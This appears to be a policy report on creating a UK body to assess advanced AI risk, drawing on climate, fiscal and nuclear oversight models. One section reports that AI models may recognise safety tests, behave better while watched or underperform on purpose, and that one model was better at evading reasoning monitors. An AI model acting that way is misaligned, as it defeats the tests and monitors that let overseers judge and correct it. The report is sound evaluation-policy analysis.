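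The deputy defence secretary and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the steering committee. The department must report its findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027, and the steering committee closes at the end of that year. Congress has no duty to respond to these executive branch officials, and no independent expert body has the right to challenge their conclusions. The report is also a poor source of public advice because it can include a classified annex.

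### Reviews for every government

Two international bodies review the evidence on AI without testing models themselves. Governments agreed to set up the first, the International AI Safety Report, at the UK's Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and AISI provides its secretariat. The report summarises research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies. Its first edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026.

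Britain's reaction to the first edition shows how little a government must do in response to such a report. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, sent a copy to the chair of a Commons committee with a covering letter (Kyle 2025). Nobody had set a deadline for the government to respond, and nine months later Birtwistle told MPs and peers that it had announced no plans to address the broad range of current risks set out in "their own" report.

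The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It appointed the 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. They serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual report that should be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. Their remit excludes military uses of AI. Governments discuss the report at a yearly UN meeting on AI governance. The Treasury Committee wants a roughly similar arrangement for the OBR's sustainability report. But no country has to attend the UN meeting or explain why it disagrees with the panel's report.

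### AI in the official forecasts

The OBR and the CBO both examine AI, but only for its possible effects on growth, employment and the public finances. In 2025 an MP asked the chancellor to commission an AI impact assessment from the OBR. A Treasury minister replied that such estimates were at the OBR's discretion (Reynolds, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). She cited the OBR's July 2025 sustainability report, which says AI could raise productivity growth by more than expected, although the size and timing of any gain remain "highly uncertain". The CBO published a report in December 2024 on how AI might affect the economy and the federal budget, and it too can decide how much attention to give the subject.

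Neither body tests models or judges whether one could help someone attack a power station. An OBR forecast would capture a disaster only through its effect on output, tax revenue and borrowing. Unlike AISI, however, the OBR has a right to a government response under the Charter. If it devoted a chapter of its next sustainability report to the fiscal risks of AI, the Treasury would have to respond to that report within a year.

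## How does AI risk differ from carbon and budgets as something to assess?

The most serious difference is that no government has set in law how much AI risk is acceptable, so an expert body would have no limit to measure against. It therefore couldn't directly copy carbon budgets or the fiscal rules, but it could copy the CCC's reports on adaptation, which have no legal limit either. The speed of change in AI is nearly as serious, because a yearly report would be out of date by the time the government replied months later. Good design could address much of the difficulty caused by the other differences.

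| | Carbon and budgets | Advanced AI | How serious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Tonnes, or a fiscal rule | No legal limit and no agreed unit | Fatal to a numerical cap, but not to a duty to respond |
| Data | Government holds or collects most of it | Companies hold most of it | Can be designed around, as far as the law reaches |
| Measurement | Imperfect but established | Tests become too easy, and models may recognise them | Can be designed around only in part |
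| Expert agreement | Strong on climate, weaker on economics | Weak | Overstated |
| Feedback | Outcomes show how good a forecast was | Works for capabilities, hardly at all for catastrophes | Can be designed around only in part |
| Speed | Years | Months | Fatal to a yearly cycle, but a law can set a shorter one |

### Something to count

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same warming effect wherever it comes from, so the CCC can add up emissions from cars, farms and power stations and compare the total with a legal cap. AI risk cannot be added up this way, because ten thousand copies of a weak model may be less dangerous than one strong model, and the danger also depends on who uses a model and which computer systems it can access.

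Even capability has no proper unit. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that one more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but one more point on an AI test doesn't always mean the same increase in capability. Tests can usually show that one model is better than another, but not that it is twice as good.

OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, as a common measure. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. The AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that perplexity covers only the first stage of training and that differences in how models divide up text affect the score. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together, although nearly three years separate them. A legal limit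 on perplexity would have missed most of what OpenAI's models learned to do in that time.

AI companies have their own thresholds, but these work differently from a cap. According to OpenAI's safety document, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI responded by adding safeguards, and released the model.

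Parliament could still choose a level of acceptable risk. In its first advice, in December 2008, the CCC aimed to keep expected global warming by 2100 close to 2°C and the chance of 4°C very low, at around 1%, and worked back from this to a cut of at least 80% in UK emissions by 2050. It could do so because climate models convert a quantity of emissions into a range of temperatures. Nobody has a model that converts an AI system's test scores into a probability of disaster, so if the law set a limit of 1% a year, the assessors could only guess whether the country was above or below it.

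### Evidence inside companies

Unlike the OBR's data, most of the evidence about advanced AI is held by private companies, and some of it concerns models that nobody outside those companies has used.

An investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows that outsiders can miss changes in the pace of AI progress. From August to October 2026, four of its researchers worked inside Anthropic with access to internal data, staff and results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating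 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

METR was there by invitation, and the terms let Anthropic remove confidential evidence from the published report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position must withdraw.

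Private companies used to hold much of the data on carbon too. Since 2005, emissions trading rules have made power stations and large factories measure their emissions, have an independent verifier check the figures, and report them. Parliament could require something similar of AI developers that want British customers.

### What a time horizon measures

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR gives the model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model can work unattended.

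In May 2026 METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). When a model can do nearly all the tasks in a test, the few that remain give little evidence of where its limit lies. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, for example, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

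METR has since added much longer tasks and published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information.

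The exact level is still uncertain, even for shorter tasks. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for errors in the human completion times might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, and could not rule out a reduction from 0% to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Assessors can therefore trust METR's estimate of the pace more than its estimate of the level.

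A horizon measured on software tasks is also weak evidence of how well a model does other work. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen.

Even within AI companies, models do worse on everyday work than on tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the companies' own data to estimate the length of task at which their models succeed 80% of the time. The estimates are about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, respectively 41 and 33 times shorter than the models' test scores imply. These figures are a good reason not to take the tests literally, but they don't show that progress has stopped. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour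 research tasks*.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it is being measured, whereas carbon dioxide does not. If the model recognises a safety test, it might behave better than in ordinary use, or fail on purpose to hide a dangerous ability. OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

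Volkswagen created a deliberate version of this problem for car regulators by fitting diesel cars with software that detected official tests and reduced nitrogen oxide emissions only while they lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. AI assessors could similarly compare test results with records of what models do in ordinary work. This would work best for common behaviour, because a model that misbehaves once in a million tasks may first do so on a task where the consequences are most serious. Volkswagen could also remove its software, whereas AI developers do not know how to remove a model's ability to recognise tests without affecting much else.

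### How far AI moves before ministers reply

If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon would double between a report published in June and a government response in October. Over the 107 days in the CCC's timetable, it would grow by a factor of 1.8. Between one annual report and the next, it would double three times, an eightfold increase.

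Published doubling times vary. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, gives about seven months for the period since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's earlier chart, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. METR's fastest figure, from January 2026, was 89 days for the period since 2024, but METR later corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements.

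| Doubling time | Growth from 30 June to 15 October | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 1.4 times | 3.3 times |
| Five months (UK AISI, cyber tasks) | 1.6 times | 5.3 times |
| Four months | 1.8 times | 8 times |
| 3.6 months | 2 times | 10 times |
| 89 days | 2.3 times | 17 times |

The Treasury has taken longer to answer the OBR than the CCC's timetable allows for replies. It answered the OBR's July 2025 report that November, according to the OBR, by which time the horizon would have doubled at the four-month rate. It took nine months to answer the previous report, long enough for the horizon to grow almost fivefold. AI can also advance while an assessment is under way. METR published its Anthropic findings 85 days after starting work, by which time the horizon would have grown by about 60%.

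It would be a mistake to project these rates far ahead. Suppose the best models can now do tasks that take a person a week, and the trend continues for five years. They would then manage tasks that take a person about seven and a half years if the doubling time is seven months, or about 650 years if it is four months. A carbon budget is set twelve years ahead, and nobody could sensibly set a limit on AI that far in advance.

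There are also reasons to doubt that either trend will last. Recent progress has depended on huge increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue. Some past growth was also easier than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of two to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so moving from three minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models also still do worse when success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

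On the other hand, growth could speed up if AI does more of the research. METR saw no obstacle at Anthropic that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

Risk does not necessarily double when the length of task a model can complete doubles. Moving from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may change little, while moving from 15 hours to 30 could let a model finish an attack like the one in AISI's simulation, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Ministers can use the calculation to judge how quickly an assessment goes out of date, but not how much the danger has grown.

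Statutory bodies can work faster when they have to. On 14 April 2020, three weeks after the first Covid lockdown began, the OBR published a scenario in which the economy shrank by 35% in one quarter. This was much too pessimistic, as the actual fall was about 20%, but it gave ministers an early official estimate of the problem's scale.

### Experts who disagree

When Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, scientists largely agreed that human emissions were warming the planet. The previous year, the UN's climate panel had called warming "unequivocal" and judged it more than 90% likely that human emissions had caused most of it since the mid-20th century. Scientists were much less sure how severe the warming would be. The panel thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would probably warm the planet by between 2°C and 4.5°C. Parliament passed the Act even though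 scientists had been giving a similarly wide range since 1979.

AI experts disagree about the timing and the evidence as well as the size of the effect. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months AI will have killed very large numbers of people or overthrown the government. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has moved his forecast for an AI that could outperform human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027. Thezvi puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at a little under 50%. Naam thinks forecasts like these rest on tests that greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work.

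Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can keep accelerating its own development. METR found a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, while OpenAI, using a similar measure on its own models, found only a small one. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited by Naam, think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the recent acceleration. The forecasts are also not fully independent of each other. Mother Jones describes the people most worried about extreme risks as a small world, and the METR report was the biggest reason for the change in the AI Futures forecasts.

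Expert disagreement about AI risk is a weaker objection to the climate analogy than critics suggest. The OBR began work in 2010, when economists disagreed sharply about how much spending cuts would damage growth, and its forecasts were still useful. An AI body could publish the range of expert views and identify which decisions depend on who is right and which do not. Better protection for power stations against cyberattacks, for example, is worth having on almost any forecast. But the lack of consensus would make it easier for a minister to reject a recommendation, because the minister could usually quote a respected expert who disagreed with it.

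### Keeping score

The OBR learns from its errors by comparing its forecasts with what happened. This method hardly works for rare catastrophes. Suppose one body puts the risk of an AI disaster at 2% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 82% if the first is right and 99% if the second is. Someone who began by thinking each equally likely to be right would, after ten years without a disaster, give the lower estimate only a 55% chance, even though the two differ by a factor of 20.

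Forecasts of AI capability are comparatively easy to check. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecasts for software "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). By November, the longest horizon was about a working week, close to the top of her range. An official body that published forecasts like hers would have a track record within a year or two.

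It could also forecast smaller incidents, such as AI agents breaking into outside systems during testing, and compare its predictions with the number that occurred. The comparison would show whether it understood how safeguards fail, but not whether its estimate for a catastrophe was right, because the worst event might happen differently from the smaller ones.

### Planning for several futures

The OBR and the CCC also have to advise on dangers they cannot predict with any precision, and both use scenarios. The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2025) describes three ways of showing uncertainty. Fan charts show a range of probabilities around a central forecast, alternative scenarios change several assumptions together, and sensitivity analysis usually changes one at a time.

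For its 50-year projections, the OBR starts with the size and age of the population, estimates what current policies would cost for people of each age, and compares the total with expected tax revenue. The gap between spending and revenue adds to debt every year, and so does interest. Suppose debt is 100% of GDP and the government spends 2% of GDP more each year than it raises, before interest. If the interest rate equals the economy's growth rate, debt reaches 200% of GDP after 50 years. If the interest rate is one percentage point higher, debt reaches about 290%. Debt at least doubles in both cases, so ministers can see that they have a problem without knowing the interest rate in 2070.

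The scenarios can include events outside economics. The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2024) covers climate damage and trends in the nation's health, as well as different assumptions about productivity and migration. *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2025) describes the risks from climate damage as "skewed to the downside", meaning that a very bad surprise is more likely than an equally large good one.

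The CCC's work on climate risk is a closer model for assessing AI. Its 2021 assessment examined 61 risks and opportunities, from flooded homes to crop pests, with the world on course for either 2°C or 4°C of warming by 2100. For each, the CCC asked how large the risk was and might become, whether existing plans would control it, and whether further action in the next five years would be worthwhile. It then placed each in one of four categories, from "more action needed" to a "watching brief". The CCC could tell ministers that they were poorly prepared for both levels of warming without predicting which the world would reach.

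An AI version could ask the same questions about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control in three futures.

| Future | Evidence that it is happening | Question for ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores rise but everyday work improves slowly | Success rates on companies' own tasks level off | Could the country cope with today's best models in many more hands? |
| Horizons keep doubling every four months or so | New models stay on the trend, including on longer tasks | Will planned defences be ready before models can overcome them? |
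| AI speeds up its own development | Progress inside companies accelerates with less human help | Who could intervene within weeks, and with what powers? |

The assessors would also need to know how long each defence takes to build. Suppose a programme to protect hospital computers takes 18 months. In that time, the horizon of the leading models would grow about sixfold if it doubled every seven months, and about 23-fold if it doubled every four. The programme has to work against the models that will exist when it is finished, so testing it only against today's would be misleading.

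These scenarios would be less reliable than those of the OBR and the CCC. Arithmetic links the figures in the OBR's scenarios, since borrowing must add to debt, and the CCC's rest on well-tested physics. Nothing comparable links a longer time horizon to a particular amount of harm, so an AI body would have to rely much more on judgement, and critics could fairly accuse it of choosing frightening scenarios. Ministers would be tempted to prepare only for the mildest scenario. A duty to respond could make them state publicly which scenario their plans assume, and MPs could then ask what they would do if a different one occurred.

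## Can a public duty to respond work when the evidence is secret?

A law can require a government to say publicly, by a set date, whether it accepts a recommendation, even if the evidence stays secret. The United States has had such a law for its nuclear weapons plants since 1988, and for about three decades the government accepted almost everything its advisers formally recommended. But the advisers need access to the secret evidence, and by 2026 officials were refusing them documents. Four of the five seats on their board were also empty.

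The CCC, the OBR and the CBO publish nearly all their evidence. An AI assessor could not, because a full account of how a model helped to design a pathogen might help someone else do it. Companies would own some of the assessor's evidence, and intelligence agencies might supply more. This material needs to stay secret for different lengths of time. A software flaw is usually safe to publish once most users have installed the fix, and a trade secret may be worthless in two years, but instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous. A law that treats all "sensitive" material alike will keep some of it secret for too long.

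### Forty-five days to accept or reject

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has about 110 staff and checks roughly 100 facilities where the US Department of Energy works on nuclear weapons or handles their waste. According to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, accidents at civilian reactors such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led lawmakers to doubt that the department could police itself. The board cannot fine the department or give it orders, but the energy secretary must answer its formal recommendations on a timetable set out in *Board recommendations* (2023), section 2286d of title 42 of the U.S. Code.

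| Stage | Time allowed | What the law makes public |
|---|---|---|
| Board shows the secretary a draft | At least 30 days before the final version | Nothing yet |
| Board issues the final recommendation | It must publish promptly | The recommendation, with 30 days for comments |
| Secretary accepts or rejects it, in whole or in part | 45 days from publication, plus up to 45 more if the board agrees | The answer and the actions planned |
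| After a rejection, the board repeats or revises its advice and the secretary decides again | 30 days from the board's notice | The final decision and the reasons |
| Secretary sends the board a plan for the accepted parts | 90 days, plus 45 if the secretary explains the delay to Congress | Nothing |
| Department completes the plan | One year, or the secretary explains the delay to Congress | Nothing |

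The first deadline is less than half the time UK ministers usually get to answer a CCC progress report. The board decides whether to allow more time, whereas UK ministers can extend their own deadline. The energy secretary also has to answer a plainer question than UK ministers, who rarely gave the CCC an unqualified yes or no. The secretary can still accept a recommendation "in part", however. In 2019 the board had to demand a formal answer on safety at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (2019).

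If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to the public, it also sends its recommendation to the president, who makes the decision. The president must promptly give congressional committees the decision and the reasons for it. The board must publish the recommendation promptly once the president has it. This route lets the board tell the public how serious it thinks the danger is without describing it in detail.

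The duties to publish do not cover classified information, and the department can also restrict some unclassified material about nuclear security. On a plain reading, the secretary must still answer a classified recommendation in writing, but the public might never learn of the recommendation. The department also makes many of the classification decisions, so it has some control over how much of the criticism outsiders can read.

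### Why the department usually agreed

The board has made about 60 formal recommendations since it began work in 1989, roughly half of them in its first five years. The CCC averaged about 60 a year between 2009 and 2020. AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, an undated profile, says the department had never formally rejected any of the board's recommendations.

That is no longer true. The department rejected Recommendation 2019-2, which concerned a plant in South Carolina that handles tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons. The board feared that an accident, such as a fire started by an earthquake, could expose nearby workers to large doses. In 2023 the board required the department to report every year on safety improvements at the plant, but the department did not deliver the report due in April 2026.

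The high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the duty to respond changes minds. The secretary sees each recommendation in draft and can object before the public knows about it. The board also deals with most problems by letter. In the 2024 financial year it sent 20 letters about safety issues, half of which required a report from the department.

The board's latest formal recommendation, in January 2024, concerned the transport of radioactive material at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The board found that the laboratory's safety analysis left out some possible accidents, such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff. Readers can understand that criticism without knowing exactly what the vehicle was carrying.

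Accepting a recommendation did not guarantee action either. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) sent Congress its annual report on its plans for carrying out accepted recommendations. Two months later the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that the department had met none of the commitments under those plans that were due or overdue in the first half of the year.

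### Who decides what the board may see

The law requires the department to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary. Congress adopted that wording in 2019, after the department tried to restrict access. At a public hearing in August 2018, the board's staff testified that they had struggled since May to get information, including some about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos (Insurance Journal, 2018). Under the amended law, the secretary can refuse access only to a person who lacks the right security clearance or does not need the information for their work. In return, the board may not publish the government's internal deliberations or anything else the law protects.

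Every six months the board must list for Congress the written requests for information that the secretary has refused. In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) reported none. A year later it listed eight refusals and described its problems with access as the most significant in its history. The department had excluded it from meetings about upcoming nuclear experiments in Nevada and refused to hand over the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex. The board also could not review the safety of electrical testers at Pantex, which could cause a serious accident if they sent stray current into a nuclear explosive.

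Several refusals followed a memo of 10 March 2026, in which two senior officials told local managers to consult headquarters before granting any request that might exceed the board's authority, and forbade them to share drafts of new safety rules. The officials had some grounds for caution, since the board has no authority over the non-nuclear buildings on these sites, and officials may write less candidly if outsiders will read their drafts. But Congress had already addressed drafts by letting the board read but not publish them. In a letter to the secretary that April, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) also objected that the officials had left out half of a key provision. The law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the board's functions, but also gives the board access to any information about those weapons that it needs for its work.

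The officials acknowledged that the secretary must respond to formal recommendations. They did not need to dispute this duty, because a board is unlikely to make a recommendation about a problem it cannot see.

The department left other requests unanswered. The law requires the board to list refusals but does not mention unanswered requests, so the board called these "constructive denials" and listed them separately. The department did not answer the April letter by its deadline. It had not responded to the July report either, according to a board spokesperson in ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. By then, the public was also getting less information from the board, which had suspended publication of many of its regular reports on the department's operations.

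In August 2026 the department announced that it had revised 46 of the directives that govern its laboratories and nuclear plants, and cancelled four. The board had asked in March to see proposed changes to safety rules, but by July it had still not received many of the drafts. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in November, lawmakers asked the department's inspector general to find out whether the department had consulted any independent overseers. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reported three days later that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

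### Four empty seats

The president nominates the members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, and the Senate confirms them. The board needs three members for a quorum, which it lacked from October 2023 to July 2024 and lost again in January 2025. Patricia Lee has been the only member since October 2025. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reports that her term ends in October 2027.

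Congress had unintentionally made this more likely. In 2019 it barred members from staying on after their terms, except to preserve a quorum, partly because quarrels between members had damaged the board's work. By October 2025 the board had only two members, too few for a quorum, so the exception didn't apply and one of them had to leave.

After a year without a quorum, the board can offer only non-binding advice, according to GAO. The Spokesman-Review calculated that the board would reach that point in January 2026. The secretary was always free to reject the board's recommendations, so the important loss is the duty to respond, which applies only to formal recommendations. A president can therefore suspend the duty by not nominating anyone, without asking Congress to change the law.

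In 2025 department officials told GAO that the board's vacancies did not affect their daily dealings with it. By April 2026, according to the board, some career officials were citing its lack of a quorum to explain why the department had not answered its other requests. The board replied that the department's duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum.

### Redaction by the prime minister

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications. Its nine members come from both Houses of Parliament and can see classified material. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, Parliament appoints them, but only from people the prime minister has nominated. They elect their own chair.

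The ISC must send each report to the prime minister before publishing it. It must remove anything that the prime minister, after consulting the committee, thinks would harm the agencies' work. The Act requires the committee to state in the published report whether it has removed anything on these grounds, and the ISC marks the gaps with asterisks. The asterisks don't show whether it removed one name or a whole page. The committee can put the removed material in a separate report to the prime minister.

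The Act gives the prime minister no deadline, so he can delay a report without redacting it. The ISC sent its report on Russia to Boris Johnson on 17 October 2019, after agreeing redactions with the agencies, and expected him to clear it within about ten working days. Parliament dissolved on 6 November with the report still unpublished. Johnson cleared it after winning the December election, but the old committee had ceased to exist and its successor did not meet until July 2020. The new members rejected Johnson's preferred chair and elected another Conservative, Julian Lewis, whom the party then expelled from its parliamentary group. The committee published the report on 21 July, 278 days after it was sent to Johnson.

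The ISC withheld a substantial annex, but its best-known criticism did not depend on secret evidence. It found that the government had not tried to establish whether Russia had interfered in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and it asked for an assessment with a public summary. The government refused the same day, saying that it had seen no evidence of successful interference and that its agencies already kept such threats under review. Readers could see that the first reason was weak, because the government was unlikely to have seen evidence it had not looked for.

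The government replies to the ISC by convention, though the Act does not require it to. It answered the committee's July 2023 report on China that September.

The ISC has complained that it lacks independence and resources. In its December 2023 annual report, it objected that its staff belonged to the Cabinet Office, parts of which it oversees, and that no prime minister had met it since 2014. In 2025 its chair, Lord Beamish, warned that it had too few staff to do its job.

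### One person with clearance

The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is a single senior lawyer, appointed by the home secretary, who can read secret documents and question intelligence officers. The reviewer reports every year on how the police and ministers use terrorism laws, and the home secretary must lay the report before Parliament. The government usually publishes a reply, again without a legal deadline.

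The reviewer can publish more than the ISC because many of the reviewer's recommendations concern the wording of laws. In 2015 David Anderson, who then held the post, examined classified evidence about surveillance and recommended that judges rather than ministers authorise interception warrants. The government chose a compromise, under which a minister issues the warrant and a judge must approve it. Anyone could compare the recommendation with the law Parliament passed in 2016 without seeing the evidence Anderson had read.

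A single reviewer costs little and can work quickly, but the work stops when that person leaves. The post of Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation was vacant for more than six months before Jonathan Hall took over in May 2019.

### What outsiders can check

| Question | US nuclear safety board | ISC | Independent Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a finding? | Usually, though a classified one could stay hidden | Yes, unless it is only in a secret report to the prime minister | Yes, if it is in a published report |
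| How serious is it? | Clear if the board uses the urgent route | Depends on the wording left after redaction | Depends on the wording |
| When is the reply due? | Within 45 days, or 90 at most | No legal deadline | No legal deadline |
| Did the government accept? | The secretary must say so | Usually clear from a voluntary reply | Usually clear from a voluntary reply |
| Did the government withhold evidence from the reviewers? | Twice-yearly list for Congress | Only if the committee complains | Only if the reviewer complains |

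Even with all these answers, outsiders may not be able to judge whether a reply is any good. Suppose an assessor secretly tells ministers that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The public learns only that the finding is severe and that ministers accepted the recommendation within 45 days. It cannot tell whether ministers took effective action or commissioned a useless study.

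One remedy is for an assessor who has read the evidence to say publicly whether the government's reply is adequate. The assessor could do this without revealing technical detail. The nuclear safety board does something like this when it repeats a recommendation that the secretary has rejected. The public would have to trust the assessor, which is harder if the government chose the assessor or, where the assessor is a board, has left most of its seats empty.

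Legislators with security clearance can provide a second check by reading a classified annex, a separate, unpublished section. They can question ministers in private, threaten to withhold money, or change the law. But they cannot tell voters what they have read, and members of the governing party may not want to embarrass ministers.

Assessors can also write recommendations that make sense without the secret evidence, as the nuclear safety board did with the transport accidents and Anderson did with warrants. For example, an assessor could recommend that every company selling synthetic DNA check its orders for dangerous sequences. This would reveal very little to an attacker, and outsiders could find out whether ministers had made the checks compulsory. If the recommendation itself would reveal a weakness, such as an unrepaired flaw in the software that runs power stations, the assessor can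 publish it after the repair. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish details, and the deadline puts pressure on the company to act.

Governments can overstate the need for secrecy. In 2026 the Pentagon's weapons-testing office removed its public reports from its website, although the law requires it to publish its annual report online. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The danger is real, since facts that are harmless separately can be revealing together. But some of the reports had been public for years, so adversaries could already have copied them. The defence secretary had also ordered cuts that reduced the office's staff by about 74%, and critics saw the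 removal as another attempt to avoid scrutiny. AI gives governments a new argument for withholding almost any technical report, so if ministers can redact an assessor's reports, someone outside the government would need to check the ministers' reasons.

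## What would an AI assessment body look like in law?

The debate about a new British body for advanced AI is mostly about its powers over companies, and much less about what ministers would have to do when it advises them. Parliament could settle ministers' duties in a short act without first deciding who should regulate AI.

### Adviser or regulator

In a joint paper in September 2024, the Tony Blair Institute and people from industry, universities and charities called for the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to be independent in law but have no power to regulate. They argued that developers work with AISI because they trust it as a technical body, and would trust it less if it policed them. They suggested copying the National Data Guardian, who is independent of the health department by law and issues guidance on health data, while a separate regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office,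 enforces the rules.

The paper also warned ministers about the recent failure of a plan for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The government set up the centre in 2018 and intended to make it an independent statutory adviser. A review of AI in public services endorsed the plan, according to ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*. The Tony Blair Institute believes the centre was less effective because it never became independent.

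The Tony Blair Institute had earlier wanted research and regulation closer together. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work* describes its plan for AI Sentinel, a national laboratory that would become the "brain" of a British regulator and an international one. A regulator that doesn't understand the models would have to take the companies' word for what the models can do. A laboratory can supply that understanding without issuing fines itself.

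*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, would turn AISI into the regulator. Separate licences would be needed to train a model using more than 10^25 calculations, to run a data centre capable of more than 10^17 calculations a second, and to build products on a licensed model. A new AI Security Board, advised by a scientific group, could order a model's shutdown. On paper, about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, would reach the data centre threshold. A data centre of that size would take just over three years to train a model at the training threshold, so the scheme would cover many sites that train nothing dangerous. Licensing them all could easily leave AISI with too little capacity for assessment.

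ControlAI has since drafted a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Parliament listed its second reading for 13 November, but without government support it had little chance of becoming law.

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, prefer a flexible regulator that would apply broad principles to the most advanced AI development. The Commons business committee's November report divides the work more sharply. According to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, ministers would decide what risks the country should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. This would create legal limits on AI risk, which do not exist now, and keep the most political decision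 with people whom voters can remove.

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, proposed a narrower bill to make AISI an independent statutory body that tests models and advises both the government and Parliament. He told the Lords that a future government could otherwise close AISI or change its purpose "overnight", according to Hansard's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). His bill did poorly in the ballot for debating time. The minister replying to the debate praised AISI and promised to fund it, but did not take up Tarassenko's proposal.

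### Proposals with a model in mind

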